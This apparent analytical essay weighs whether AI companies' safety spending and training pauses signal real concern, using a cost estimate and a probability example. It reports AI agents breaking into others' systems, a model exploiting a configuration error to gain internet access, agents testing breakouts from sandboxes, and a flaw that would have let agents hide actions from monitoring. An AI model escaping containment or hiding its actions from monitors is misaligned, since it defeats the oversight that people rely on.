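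At $600,000 each, those 150 engineers cost $90 million a year, which is the gross diversion. The net diversion depends on what they would otherwise have built. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past 12 months, or about $1 billion a year for all 150. That surely overstates what Anthropic gave up, since its existing products would keep selling without these engineers, but the net diversion could easily exceed their salaries.

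The pause in training may have cost less than it appears. Anthropic runs its computers as a single pool, and Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that customers want more computing power than it has. Machines that stopped training could therefore have served paying customers. The main loss would have been a delay to the next model.

Companies in a race avoid delay, and pauses have fewer side benefits than safety research, so a pause should be better evidence of concern than a budget. Suppose a developer would pause in 20 per cent of cases where it saw severe danger and 4 per cent of cases where it saw mild danger. A pause would then raise an observer's probability of severe danger from 50 to 83 per cent, while no pause would lower it only to 45 per cent.

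They still have other causes. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's systems needs to reassure customers and regulators. Anthropic was also reacting to more than a rival's accident, since the first risk factor in its prospectus, as Mint quotes it, is that its own models "have in the past behaved" in unintended or misaligned ways. An observer who knew about the breach should learn less from the pause than the 83 per cent suggests, because the breach had already shown that OpenAI's controls were inadequate.

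The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Mowshowitz thinks the company used the filing to play down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the delay is more convincing evidence because Anthropic had little reason to advertise it to investors. The filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence. An expert on share offerings told CBS News, for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public.

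OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. During the exercise, OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on other people's systems.

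In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, and the company would then have missed the warning signs that are supposed to prompt safety work. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

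The danger may be serious even if a pause is short, because a company may restart once it has fixed the faults it knows about or can no longer afford to wait. The September pause would also have cost OpenAI about as much if its agents had tried to break out and failed. The flaws the agents found are therefore better evidence of the danger than the pause is.
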